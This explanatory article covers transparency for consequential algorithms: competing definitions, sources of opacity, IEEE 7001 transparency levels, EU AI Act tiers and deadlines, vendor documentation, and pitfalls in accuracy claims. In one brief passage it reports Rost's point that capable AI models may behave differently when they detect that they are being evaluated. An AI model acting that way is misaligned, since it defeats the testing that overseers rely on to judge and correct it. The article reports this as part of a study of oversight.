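# Transparency for consequential algorithms: disclosure, independent testing, inspection and certification

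## What transparency is, and how it differs from explainability and interpretability

Algorithmic transparency is the practice of giving people honest, usable information about the automated systems that affect them. It became a public concern as banks, employers, courts, hospitals and welfare offices handed parts of their decisions to software whose workings outsiders could not see. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence included transparency, more than included any other principle. Writers agree much less about what the word means. They sometimes use "transparency" in place of "explainability" or "interpretability", so a buyer who asks a software company for one may well receive another.

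Suppose a bank turns down an application for a $15,000 car loan. A loan officer typed the applicant's details into a program that the bank licenses from another company, and the program returned a score below the bank's cut-off. The applicant wants to know which facts counted against the application, whether those facts are correct, and what to do if they are wrong. The bank wants to know whether the score predicts missed payments among its own customers, who may not resemble the people whose records the software company used to build the program. A financial regulator needs to know how the program treats tens of thousands of applicants, and whether it puts legally protected groups at a disadvantage.

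If the applicant sues, an expert witness will have to reconstruct a single decision months or years later, which requires good records of the program version then running, the data it received and the cut-off in force. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this requirement "traceability" and points out that nobody can compute an explanation afterwards if the right data no longer exist.

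Since these needs differ, a system can be transparent to one party and closed to another. Winfield and colleagues describe a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE, P7001 (later IEEE 7001), which for this reason grades transparency separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

### The parts of a decision and the parties to it

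An algorithm is a procedure for turning inputs into an output. A model is the rule used in a given case, often one that a computer has derived from past data. Here, it converts an applicant's details into a score. An algorithm is consequential when its output materially affects a person's money, liberty, health, work or safety.

The system includes the model as well as the data, the software, the settings, and the people and procedures around them. In the loan case, the cut-off and any habit loan officers have of approving applicants who fall a few points short are part of the system but not the model. A person could therefore understand the model perfectly and still not know why the bank refused the loan.

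The vendor is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions. A bank that writes its own scoring software is both. An assessor is anyone outside the vendor and the deployer who tests, inspects, audits or certifies the system, such as a regulator's technical staff, an accountancy firm, a university researcher or a journalist.

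### Competing definitions

People in this field often cite four sets of definitions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers all three terms. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) as a common vocabulary for what to disclose, and covered explainability and interpretability separately in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). P7001 has its own definitions. The fourth set is in *Explainable AI* (2019), from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

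| Source | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | The extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs | A representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation ("how") | The meaning of an output in light of the system's purpose ("why") |
| ISO/IEC | Stakeholders receive relevant information about the system | In a separate document | In a separate document |
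| Winfield and colleagues, on P7001 | A transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and meaningful to the recipient | The extent to which non-experts have access to the system's internal state and decision-making | No separate definition |
| Royal Society | Some level of access to the data or the algorithm | A wide range of users can understand why or how the system reached a conclusion | Some sense of how the technology works |

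The clearest conflict is over whether explainability is a kind of transparency. P7001 defines explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use, so a bank that sends accurate, readable reasons with its refusals is transparent to that extent. NIST treats the terms as "distinct characteristics that support each other", where transparency concerns what happened in the system. Under NIST's definitions, the same bank has explained its refusals, but a regulator could still fairly complain that it has published nothing about the system.

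NIST and the Royal Society also differ over interpretability, a less obvious conflict that could do more damage in a contract. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why, and suggests that a vendor can often address risks to interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction. The Royal Society uses "interpretability" for something closer to understanding how the system works. A vendor whose contract calls for an "interpretable" model could therefore meet the requirement in NIST's sense with a sentence of reasons, while a buyer who had the Royal Society's sense in mind would get much less than they expected.

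Academic definitions also conflict. Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" for questions about how the model functions and "transparency" for how people designed, tested and govern the system. *Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Algorithmic Decision-making Processes* (Lepri, Oliver and colleagues, 2018) takes almost the opposite position, defining transparency as the understandability of a specific model. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent only if a person can contemplate all of it at once. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, includes interpretability in transparency, together with the idea that a decision should be open to justification.

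Mittelstadt concedes that there are no broadly agreed definitions, and the texts that define the terms can be archived or revised. The Royal Society has archived its briefing with a notice that it may not reflect the Society's current position. NIST is revising its framework, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That list does not include transparency, but a revision could still change the framework's wording on it.

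Anyone drafting a law or a purchase contract would do better to describe the property they want than to rely on the term alone. The most workable definitions keep the three terms separate. Transparency means that people with a stake in a system get honest, relevant information about it in a form they can use. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give people, including non-experts, the reasons for an output. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself turns inputs into outputs. The honesty requirement comes from P7001 and is missing from the other three definitions. It matters a good deal in practice.

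### One loan model in three versions

The distinctions may look like hair-splitting until one tries them on the car loan.

Suppose the model is a neural network, which learns a very large set of numerical weights from past examples, and the vendor publishes everything about it, including the code, the weights, the training records with names removed, and a plain account of how often the model errs and for whom. Even then, nobody can follow the route from an applicant's income and payment history to the score. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the functions that such networks learn as still relatively incomprehensible, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) adds that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal what led to a specific output. The drafters of P7001 debated whether a thing can count as transparent when people can inspect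 every part of it but not understand its behaviour. The answer probably depends on who is asking. A regulator who wants error rates by group has them, and the applicant can read the plain account of the model's mistakes but can learn nothing from a file of weights.

Suppose the bank replaces the network with a ten-line scorecard. Its rules include adding 15 points for three years with the same employer, deducting 20 for a missed payment in the past year, and deducting 10 for living in certain postcodes. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 60. The sum is simple enough for a schoolchild to check, so the model is highly interpretable, but the vendor treats it as a trade secret and nobody outside the company sees it. The applicant scored 55 and was refused, but would have scored 65 and received the loan without the deduction for postcode. An expert who saw the scorecard would find this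 quickly, and might also find that the postcode stands in for race, which Lepri and colleagues note can happen even when the lender has removed race from the data.

Some models used in practice are simple but secret. One is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes it as a statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess. Trade-secret protection prevents such a review. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method but allowed judges to go on using the tool, with written warnings and on condition that it did not determine the sentence.

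In the remaining version, the vendor discloses nothing about the model, but the software attaches a sentence of explanation to every refusal. The applicant reads that their income is low relative to the amount requested. This is clear and plausible, and most people would accept it, but it may be untrue. The applicant's postcode may have caused the refusal, while a separate routine picked a respectable reason from a list. The Royal Society warned that plausible-seeming explanations could mislead users about how well a system works. Explanations can also mislead without bad faith. Many explanation tools build a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, and Mittelstadt notes that an imitation built to explain individual outputs is accurate for only a limited part of the original.

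This model is explainable without being transparent if the sentence is true, and only looks explainable if it is false. An outsider can't tell which is the case, so a bank learns very little when its vendor says the system can explain its decisions.

### Three sources of opacity and their remedies

The three models are opaque for different reasons. In the usual account, published in 2016, the researcher Jenna Burrell traced opacity to deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical literacy, and the scale and complexity of machine learning. Lepri and colleagues pair each source with a remedy, which is useful because a remedy applied to the wrong source achieves nothing.

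Keeping an algorithm secret is a choice, and legislators can reverse it by compelling disclosure or pushing decision-makers towards open-source software. Lepri and colleagues expect powerful commercial and governmental interests to resist, but they also give legitimate reasons for keeping some information confidential. Loan applicants who knew which details raised a score could change those details without becoming more likely to repay. Inputs may include private data, and financial rules may limit what a bank can release. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) likewise describes secrecy as hard to solve and adds that solving it may not always be desirable. These reasons count against public disclosure, but much less against confidential access for a regulator or a court's expert.

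Disclosure does not help people who cannot understand what the vendor discloses. To address this, Lepri and colleagues recommend better public education in computing, and independent experts who can advise the people affected. Only the expert is realistic for a loan applicant, because hardly anyone will study statistics to contest a car loan.

Even experts can fail to understand a model because of its scale. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes Burrell's idea as "cognitive mismatch": the model optimises across a great many variables at once, and human reasoning does not work that way. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the related point that someone with the expertise to understand a model may still be unable to do so because it has too many connections for any person to examine.

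To address scale, Lepri and colleagues would use a model simple enough to interpret, even though it might be less accurate. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* proposes keeping the complicated model and equipping the system to explain itself, which would also help with technical illiteracy. The case for the simpler model is stronger for a decision like the car loan, because an added explanation needs checking against the model it describes, and the Royal Society observes that for some applications an interpretable model is no less accurate. The choice is harder where the complicated model predicts much better, as it may in reading medical scans.

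Burrell's account suggests what disclosure would achieve in each version of the loan example. A disclosure order would reveal the secret scorecard, but it would add nothing to the published network, whose vendor has already disclosed everything. The model that only issues reasons would have to be disclosed before anyone could tell whether it is also complex.

Rost has since extended the list to six forms, covering institutions as well as models. One form is volume. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and its staff could review any one of them but struggle with the whole portfolio. In the forms least like Burrell's, a system behaves differently when it detects that someone is evaluating it, or a company writes, runs and interprets its own oversight. Rost argues that disclosure no longer works as a remedy in those cases, but offers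 this as a hypothesis based on one analyst's ratings of six cases. It applies far more to the most capable AI models than to credit scoring, since a scorecard does not behave differently when it is tested.

### Whether seeing a system is enough

Some critics think the emphasis on transparency is misplaced. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford argue that people too readily equate being able to see a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They trace that habit to older ideals of transparency, set out ten limitations of the ideal, and propose forms of accountability that start from those limitations. The technology scholar danah boyd (2016) was blunter in *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, remarks prepared for a discussion at the European Parliament. She wrote that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope", and called it technically untenable and a distraction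 from the real politics at stake.

The loan models illustrate much of this. People can see all of the published network but understand little of it. If the vendor published the scorecard instead, the applicant would understand it completely but still have no loan, because knowing about the postcode rule does not give the applicant the power to change it. That power has to come from elsewhere, such as an appeal procedure, a discrimination statute or a regulator willing to act. Lepri and colleagues also describe technical limits to transparency. A program that makes random choices can produce unpredictable results even when its code is open, and a model that updates itself after each decision may no longer be the one the vendor documented.

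Access to an algorithm is not enough to understand or govern it, but both require access. An appeal panel, for example, cannot strike out a postcode rule if it does not know the rule exists. NIST writes that "accountability presupposes transparency". Its framework acknowledges that a transparent system may be inaccurate or unfair, but notes that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is.

This reply is mostly right but needs some qualification. As Rost points out, a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding a system's internal architecture. The regulator does need some reason to give the order, but complaints or data on outcomes may provide one without any access to the code. Access also doesn't require publication. Lepri and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let a decision-maker prove that a secret rule has a certain property without revealing the rule. In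 these cases someone still receives reliable information about the system, though far less than many campaigners want disclosed. Ananny and Crawford's criticism is therefore a reason not to treat publication as sufficient, but it doesn't refute the case for access.

### The available mechanisms

Information about a system reaches people by five main routes. Disclosure is a statement or a set of documents from the vendor or deployer. In outside testing, also called black-box testing, an assessor judges the system from its inputs and outputs alone. Inspection means examining the code, data, model internals and records. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a system has been shown to meet specified requirements. ISO/IEC calls such a statement a "declaration" when a vendor makes it about its own product, and buyers should not confuse the two. Notice is information given to the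 individual affected. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, distinguishes in its guidance *What goes into an explanation?* between information about how an organisation governs its system and information about what happened in a particular decision, and a refused applicant may need both.

An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated claims or criteria. An auditor may use documents, outside testing, inspection or all three, so an audit is not a sixth route.

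| Mechanism | Who learns | What they learn about the loan system | What they still do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The bank, the regulator, sometimes the public | The vendor's account of purpose, data, accuracy and limits | Whether the account is true |
| Outside testing | The assessor, and readers of any published results | How scores change with the inputs, for example when only the postcode differs | The rule that produces the change |
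| Inspection | A few people with access, often bound to confidentiality | The actual rule, the data behind it and the records of past decisions | With a large neural network, often the reason for a particular score |
| Certification | Anyone who relies on the certificate | That a third party found the specified requirements met | Anything outside those requirements, and usually the evidence |
| Notice to individuals | The applicant | That an algorithm played a part, the reasons given, and how to contest the refusal | How the system treats everyone else |

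## Deciding how much transparency a decision calls for

Few organisations have the resources to use all five mechanisms on every program they run, and for most programs the effort would be wasted. A bank that inspects the code behind its car-loan scores need not do the same for the software that chooses pictures for its website. Somebody has to decide how much transparency each decision calls for, preferably before the bank signs a contract with the vendor. Records that nobody kept cannot be recovered later, and a vendor has little reason to grant access that the buyer did not negotiate at the start.

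### Questions that set the stakes

Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. How bad is an error for the person it affects?
2. Can anyone reverse it?
3. How many people does the system reach?
4. Can those people refuse the system's use, or appeal against the result?
5. Would errors show without special effort?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has a similar list of criteria. The Act names certain uses as high-risk, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add others. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, an unofficial copy of the provision, gives eleven criteria for adding them, including how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can reasonably opt out, and how easy the outcome is to correct.

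Some of the criteria are stricter than the plain questions suggest. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. The Commission must also consider any imbalance of power, which matters for an applicant who could in theory refuse automated scoring but needs the car to get to work. Existing legal remedies, other than the right to sue for damages, can lower the assessed risk.

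None of the eleven criteria concerns whether anyone would notice an error, which is a serious omission. If a navigation app sends drivers down a closed road, they complain the same day. But a bank whose loan model refuses people who would have repaid never discovers the mistake, because it never lends to them. It only discovers the opposite mistake, when an approved borrower stops paying. Hidden errors can continue for years, so a moderate harm that nobody would notice may call for more transparency than a worse one that is immediately obvious.

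There is no accepted formula for combining the answers. Severity probably has to come first, because if the worst possible error is trivial, the other questions hardly matter. If it isn't trivial, a bad answer to any other question is a reason to demand more transparency.

### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

Once the stakes are clear, a buyer needs to state the required transparency precisely enough for someone to check it. IEEE 7001, the engineering standard that grades transparency by audience, offers a way to do this. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that it was published as IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield and colleagues, who helped draft the standard, give the fullest public explanation of it, but they describe a 2020 draft, and the published wording may differ.

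The standard has a separate transparency scale for each of its five groups, from users to expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, the most that is achievable. Every defined level requires a specific property of the system or its documents, and the assessor checks only whether that property is demonstrably present. Assessors give no partial marks and calculate no overall average.

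The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed product of the time would already have. Higher levels go beyond common practice, and a few depend on techniques that were still research topics. Winfield and colleagues give shortened definitions for robots and two of the groups:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident |
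| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | The same log, with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

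The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 2 and 3. The users' levels don't build on each other this way, so a designer may supply the simulation without the manual. A robot can also have a high level for one group and a low level for another.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and a user manual alone could be enough for that. Winfield and colleagues themselves warn that saying only that a system complies would be misleading. A buyer should ask which level the system reached for each group, and ask for the evidence.

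The standard has two uses, at different points in a purchase. Before or during a product's design, a System Transparency Specification sets the levels the product must reach and gives reasons for them. A System Transparency Assessment records the levels an existing product reaches. A hospital could write the specification into its contract and commission the assessment on delivery. If it skips the specification, it may find out only from the assessment that the product keeps no log.

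### The robot toy and the hospital cleaning robot

Winfield and colleagues give a fictional example of each use. They assess RoboTED, an internet-connected teddy bear with a chatbot, face recognition and cameras for eyes. They write the specification for nextVac, a maker of household vacuum robots that wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes.

| Group | Robot toy: levels reached | Hospital cleaning robot: levels required |
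|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents and an online visual guide | 1 and 2: a manual and an online guide for operators and facilities managers |
| General public | 1: the toy announces that it is a robot | 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what it is doing, visible cues show its sensors, and public information covers the data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 2: descriptions of the system and its validation | 3: the same, plus a simulation of the robot |
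| Accident investigators | 2: a data log | 3: a log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: an ethical risk assessment | 4: quality certification, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and complete audit trails |

The toy bear's level 2 for accident investigators assumes that the manufacturer fitted an event recorder. An earlier ethical risk assessment had recommended one because the bear kept no event log, which made accidents nearly impossible to investigate.

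The specification for the cleaning robot also explains why it does not require more transparency. The robot has few behaviours and does not learn, so investigators can manage without logged reasons, and lights and sounds can take the place of a "why" function. Explaining such limits is perhaps the most useful habit for a buyer to copy, because a vendor will find it harder to justify in writing why applicants do not need reasons than to leave the entry blank.

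The standard does not determine which level of transparency is enough. Winfield and colleagues leave that to an ethical risk assessment, and they give two reasons not to always demand the maximum. They cite research in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model, and they note that the bear's explanations could reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

### Three software systems compared

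The following comparison is illustrative. The systems are invented, and the levels are a judgement adapted from the definitions for robots.

A streaming service recommends songs to 5 million listeners. A vendor sells CV-screening software to 300 employers. One of them receives 2,000 applications for 20 posts, and its recruiters read only the 200 that the software ranks highest. A hospital uses software that monitors patients' vital signs and test results and alerts a nurse when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

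| Question | Music recommender | CV screener | Hospital alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is an error? | A dull song | A lost chance of a job | A missed alert can cost a life; false alarms waste time and dull attention |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Yes, by skipping the song | Rarely, once the employer has filled the post | Often not |
| How many people does it reach? | 5 million | Every applicant to 300 employers | Every patient on the monitored wards |
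| Can they refuse or appeal? | Yes | Only by not applying, and few would know there was anything to appeal | Hardly, and some are unconscious |
| Would errors show? | At once | No, because nobody learns how the unread applicants would have performed | In part: staff see false alarms, and see patients deteriorate |

For the music service, level 1 is enough for listeners and the public, which means a help page and a note that software picks the songs. Level 0 for the other groups does no obvious harm, even though this system reaches far more people than the hospital's does.

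For the hospital alert, nurses need level 3, so that each alert comes with the readings that triggered it. A "what if" function would add little for someone with two minutes to decide whether to call a doctor. Investigators need level 4, a log with reasons, because the hospital will have to reconstruct missed cases. Certifiers need more than level 3. Winfield and colleagues say the higher levels may involve source code, details of the training data, and everything needed to repeat the validation.

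The CV screener calls for at least as much transparency, although its mistakes are unlikely to kill anyone. A rejected applicant can use answers to both "why was I ranked low?" and "what if I had listed my evening course?", so levels 3 and 4 for users are worth having. Under the standard, however, the recruiter is the user, and the applicant seems to fall under the general public, whose lower levels cover little more than the fact that a machine is involved and what data it collects. An employer buying the screener would have to extend the users' levels to applicants explicitly. It should also ask for certifiers' access and a full log, since hidden errors will be found only if someone looks for them.

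### The AI Act's tiers and dates

The AI Act sorts systems into tiers, so a buyer has a starting point. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. A system can enter the high-risk tier by two routes, which have different deadlines.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; emotion recognition in workplaces | Ban | 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
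| High risk: listed uses | CV sorting; credit scoring; exam scoring | Technical documentation and other requirements | 2 December 2027 |
| High risk: regulated products | AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery | Similar requirements, alongside the product's own safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency risk | Generators of synthetic images, sound, video or text | Disclosure, such as marking the output as artificial | 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on the market |
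| Minimal or no risk | Probably the music recommender | No tier-specific duties | Not applicable |

The two high-risk dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. (The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) gives the adoption date as 29 May, but the Official Journal, where EU law is published, gives 8 July.) Legislators postponed the original dates, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not postpone the disclosure duties generally, as the law firm Steptoe points out.

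The CV screener is high-risk because screening CVs is a listed use. The sepsis alert is high-risk under the product route if it counts as a medical device that requires an outside safety assessment, or as a safety component of such a device.

Under the amended law, a high-risk system that reaches the market before its deadline is exempt from the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so if the vendor lawfully sells one copy of the CV screener in November 2027, it can still sell the unchanged version in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private employer who wants documentation for an exempt system will have to get it by contract.

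### Whether high stakes require an interpretable model

Neither the tiers nor the IEEE levels settle whether a high-stakes decision should ever rest on a model that nobody can understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that it usually should not, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin reasons that if an added explanation matched a complicated model perfectly, it could replace the model. Because the match is imperfect, the explanation is wrong for some people, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether they are one of them.

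Rudin also disputes that interpretability reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts such as income or age. In one example, using records from Broward County, Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the secret reoffending score from the *Loomis* case. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

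The argument depends on such a model existing for the task, and on somebody having the skill and budget to find it. It also depends on people who can read a model catching its mistakes, and the evidence for that is weaker. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments on predicting apartment prices in which people who could see a simple model's workings were worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much to take in.

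The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite side for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without an agreed explanation of how it works. Medical theories that seemed to explain a treatment have often proved false. London therefore puts careful testing ahead of explanation. He would require evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a defined task, and would restrict it to that task.

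For this to work, the outcome must be measurable and the tests must resemble real use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a system that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it arose because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A model containing the rule could score well on further records from the same hospitals and still be dangerous if staff used it to decide whom to send home. On London's approach, the mistake would be to use a model that predicts deaths to decide admissions without testing it for that task. This is fair, but researchers recognised the danger because they could read the rule.

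In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues raise the possibility that people are demanding more of machines than of each other. A judge gives reasons for a sentence but not an account of the brain activity behind it, and people's stated reasons are sometimes rationalisations. Zerilli and colleagues would accept the kind of explanation from a machine that we accept from a person, which gives the considerations that counted in the decision, without requiring anyone to understand the machine's internal workings.

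That comparison holds only if the machine gives its actual reasons. A loan program that just picks a respectable sentence from a list fails even the human standard. Human decisions also have safeguards that software lacks unless someone builds them. A lawyer can question a loan officer under oath, and a manager can overrule one. A faulty model also affects every applicant in the same way, while a prejudiced officer affects only one branch. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply to Zerilli and colleagues that some situations do justify a stricter standard for algorithms.

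The disagreement between Rudin and London narrows once we consider a task's data and outcomes. London's position is strongest for the sepsis alert, which the hospital can test thoroughly because sepsis shows up in its records within days. The CV screener and the loan model use mostly simple facts, and they can't be fully tested because the outcomes of rejected people are unknown, so Rudin has the better case there. In either setting, the buyer can easily adopt her milder proposal and ask the vendor how much accuracy would be lost with the best interpretable model.

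### How tiering fails

Every scheme of this kind classifies a use, but an organisation that has bought a tool can put it to a new use without changing its code. COMPAS, for example, was intended for corrections staff deciding on treatment, supervision and parole. Judges then began to see its scores at sentencing, and the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* acknowledged that the tool had not been designed for that purpose. A level of transparency suited to planning someone's treatment is hardly adequate for deciding whether to send them to prison.

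General-purpose AI makes it easier to use an ordinary tool for a high-risk purpose, since a recruiter can paste CVs into a chatbot. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a tool as high-risk if its vendor presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promote them. Under the guidelines, an organisation that uses an ordinary tool for a high-risk purpose can also take on the legal duties of a provider, the Act's term for the vendor.

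The second rule has an awkward result. Suppose an employer licenses a text summariser and uses it to rank job applicants, even though the vendor has clearly ruled out converting it into a high-risk system. The employer then has a provider's duties. The amended Act normally requires the original vendor to help with documents and technical access, but it exempts a vendor that has ruled out the change. The employer must therefore document a system whose inner workings it has never seen, and the applicants are no better informed than before.

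Vendors also classify their own systems, which the European Commission describes as self-assessment supervised by national authorities. A vendor whose product falls under a listed use can still conclude that it poses no significant risk and exempt it. The vendor must document that conclusion before sale and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but reduced the information vendors must provide. Choosing the lower tier saves the vendor money, and an authority has to suspect a problem before it asks for the assessment.

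Having a human make the final decision may not be enough to place a tool in the lower tier. According to the lawyer Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool may still be high-risk under the draft if it materially influences an employment decision. That would cover the CV screener, whose recruiters decide freely among 200 applications but never open the other 1,800. The guidelines will not be binding, even once final. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission expected to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

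Some consequential algorithms may fall outside the tiers entirely, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets that definition. A loan scorecard with points that a credit manager set by hand might not be covered, while a machine-learned model that refuses the same applicants would be high-risk. A refused applicant loses the car in both cases, so a deployer that wants its transparency to match the stakes should answer the five questions itself, whatever tier the vendor has chosen, and again whenever the tool gets a new use.

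## Getting information from the vendor

Most of the information a deployer needs about a system has to come from the vendor, which chose the data, ran the tests and knows best where the system fails. But the vendor also wants to make a sale, so a deployer that asks only for "full documentation" may get a brochure and a security certificate. It will do better if it and the vendor agree on a list of specific items before it signs the contract.

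### What to ask for

ISO/IEC 12792, the international vocabulary for disclosure, provides a structure for the list. ISO/IEC charges 181 Swiss francs for the 45-page document, but anyone can read the table of contents for free, and that is enough to draft a first request. It sorts information into four levels:

| Level | What ISO/IEC includes | What a hospital might ask about a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
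| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, effects on the environment | Who labelled the training records, and under what conditions? |
| System | Intended purposes, precluded uses, limitations, logging, configuration, performance, governance | On which wards should staff not rely on it? |
| Model | Type of technology, how the vendor built it, dependence on other models, correctness | Does it contain a model from another company? |
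| Dataset | Provenance, properties, biases, preparation, maintenance | Which hospitals and years do the records cover? |

The document explains what each item means and why different people might need it. A contract should still list the items the buyer wants, because citing only the standard lets the vendor choose which items to provide.

A buyer should make sure to ask the vendor for excluded uses as well as intended ones, since a vendor can describe the intended use so broadly that it rules nothing out. Staff can also cite an explicit exclusion when a manager proposes a new use for an old tool.

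The buyer needs to know whose records the vendor used to train the model, from which places and years, and who was missing. It also needs to know what outcome the records contained, because that is what the model learns to predict. A sepsis model trained on billing codes predicts which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis, which is similar to, but not the same as, predicting which patients will have it, as the nurses want to know.

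The vendor should report performance separately for each group the system will affect, along with the number of people tested in each group. An error rate of 5% for women over 80 means little if the vendor tested only 20 of them, because it rests on a single mistake. A vendor that lists no known limits has either not looked for them or decided not to mention them. It helps to ask when the system last failed and what the company changed afterwards.

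The buyer should find out what the system logs about each decision, how long it keeps the logs and who can read them. The version history should give the date of every update, what changed, and whether the vendor repeated its tests.

A model can perform worse over time even if nobody changes it. ISO/IEC distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcome changes. A lender experiences data drift if it starts to attract younger applicants. It experiences concept drift if a postal strike delays thousands of payments, because a missed payment is then weaker evidence that someone will default.

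### Model cards and datasheets

Much of this list goes back to two proposals by AI researchers. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, points out that electronics manufacturers supply a datasheet with even simple components, and that training data had no equivalent. It lists questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses to avoid, and who maintains it.

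Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, Gebru among them, did something similar for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that states a model's intended use, test results and limits. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the results broken down by group. In one of their examples, a program that detects smiles in photographs wrongly reported smiles on older men more often than on other people, which a single overall figure would have hidden.

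Model cards spread widely, but the person who fills one in can leave out whatever is awkward or tedious. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Card writers completed the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Buyers therefore often found nothing under limitations and evaluation, two of the headings they needed most.

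### How to read "95% accurate"

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a program that detects a condition affecting 2% of patients, and describes the program as "95% accurate". On a generous reading, it catches 95% of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who do not (its specificity). Among 10,000 patients, 200 have the condition and the program catches 190 of them. It also raises false alarms for 490 of the other 9,800, or 5%. So 190 of the 680 alerts are correct, or about 28%.

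Patients without the condition outnumber those with it by 49 to 1, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. The program can still be useful. A hospital might accept the false alarms if a nurse can check an alert in two minutes, and reject them if every alert leads to a risky treatment.

The vendor's phrase could also mean something much worse. Strictly, accuracy is the share of all patients whom the program classifies correctly, and very different programs can have the same accuracy:

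| Program, tested on 10,000 patients | Correct alerts | False alarms | Cases missed | Accuracy | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity and specificity | 190 | 490 | 10 | 95% | 28% |
| Catches only one case in ten | 20 | 320 | 180 | 95% | 6% |
| Never raises an alert | 0 | 0 | 200 | 98% | No alerts |

The most accurate program in the table does nothing at all.

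The share of correct alerts also depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. If the vendor tested the first program on records in which half the patients had the condition, 95% of the alerts would be correct. A salesperson could truthfully quote that figure to a hospital where only 28% of alerts would be correct.

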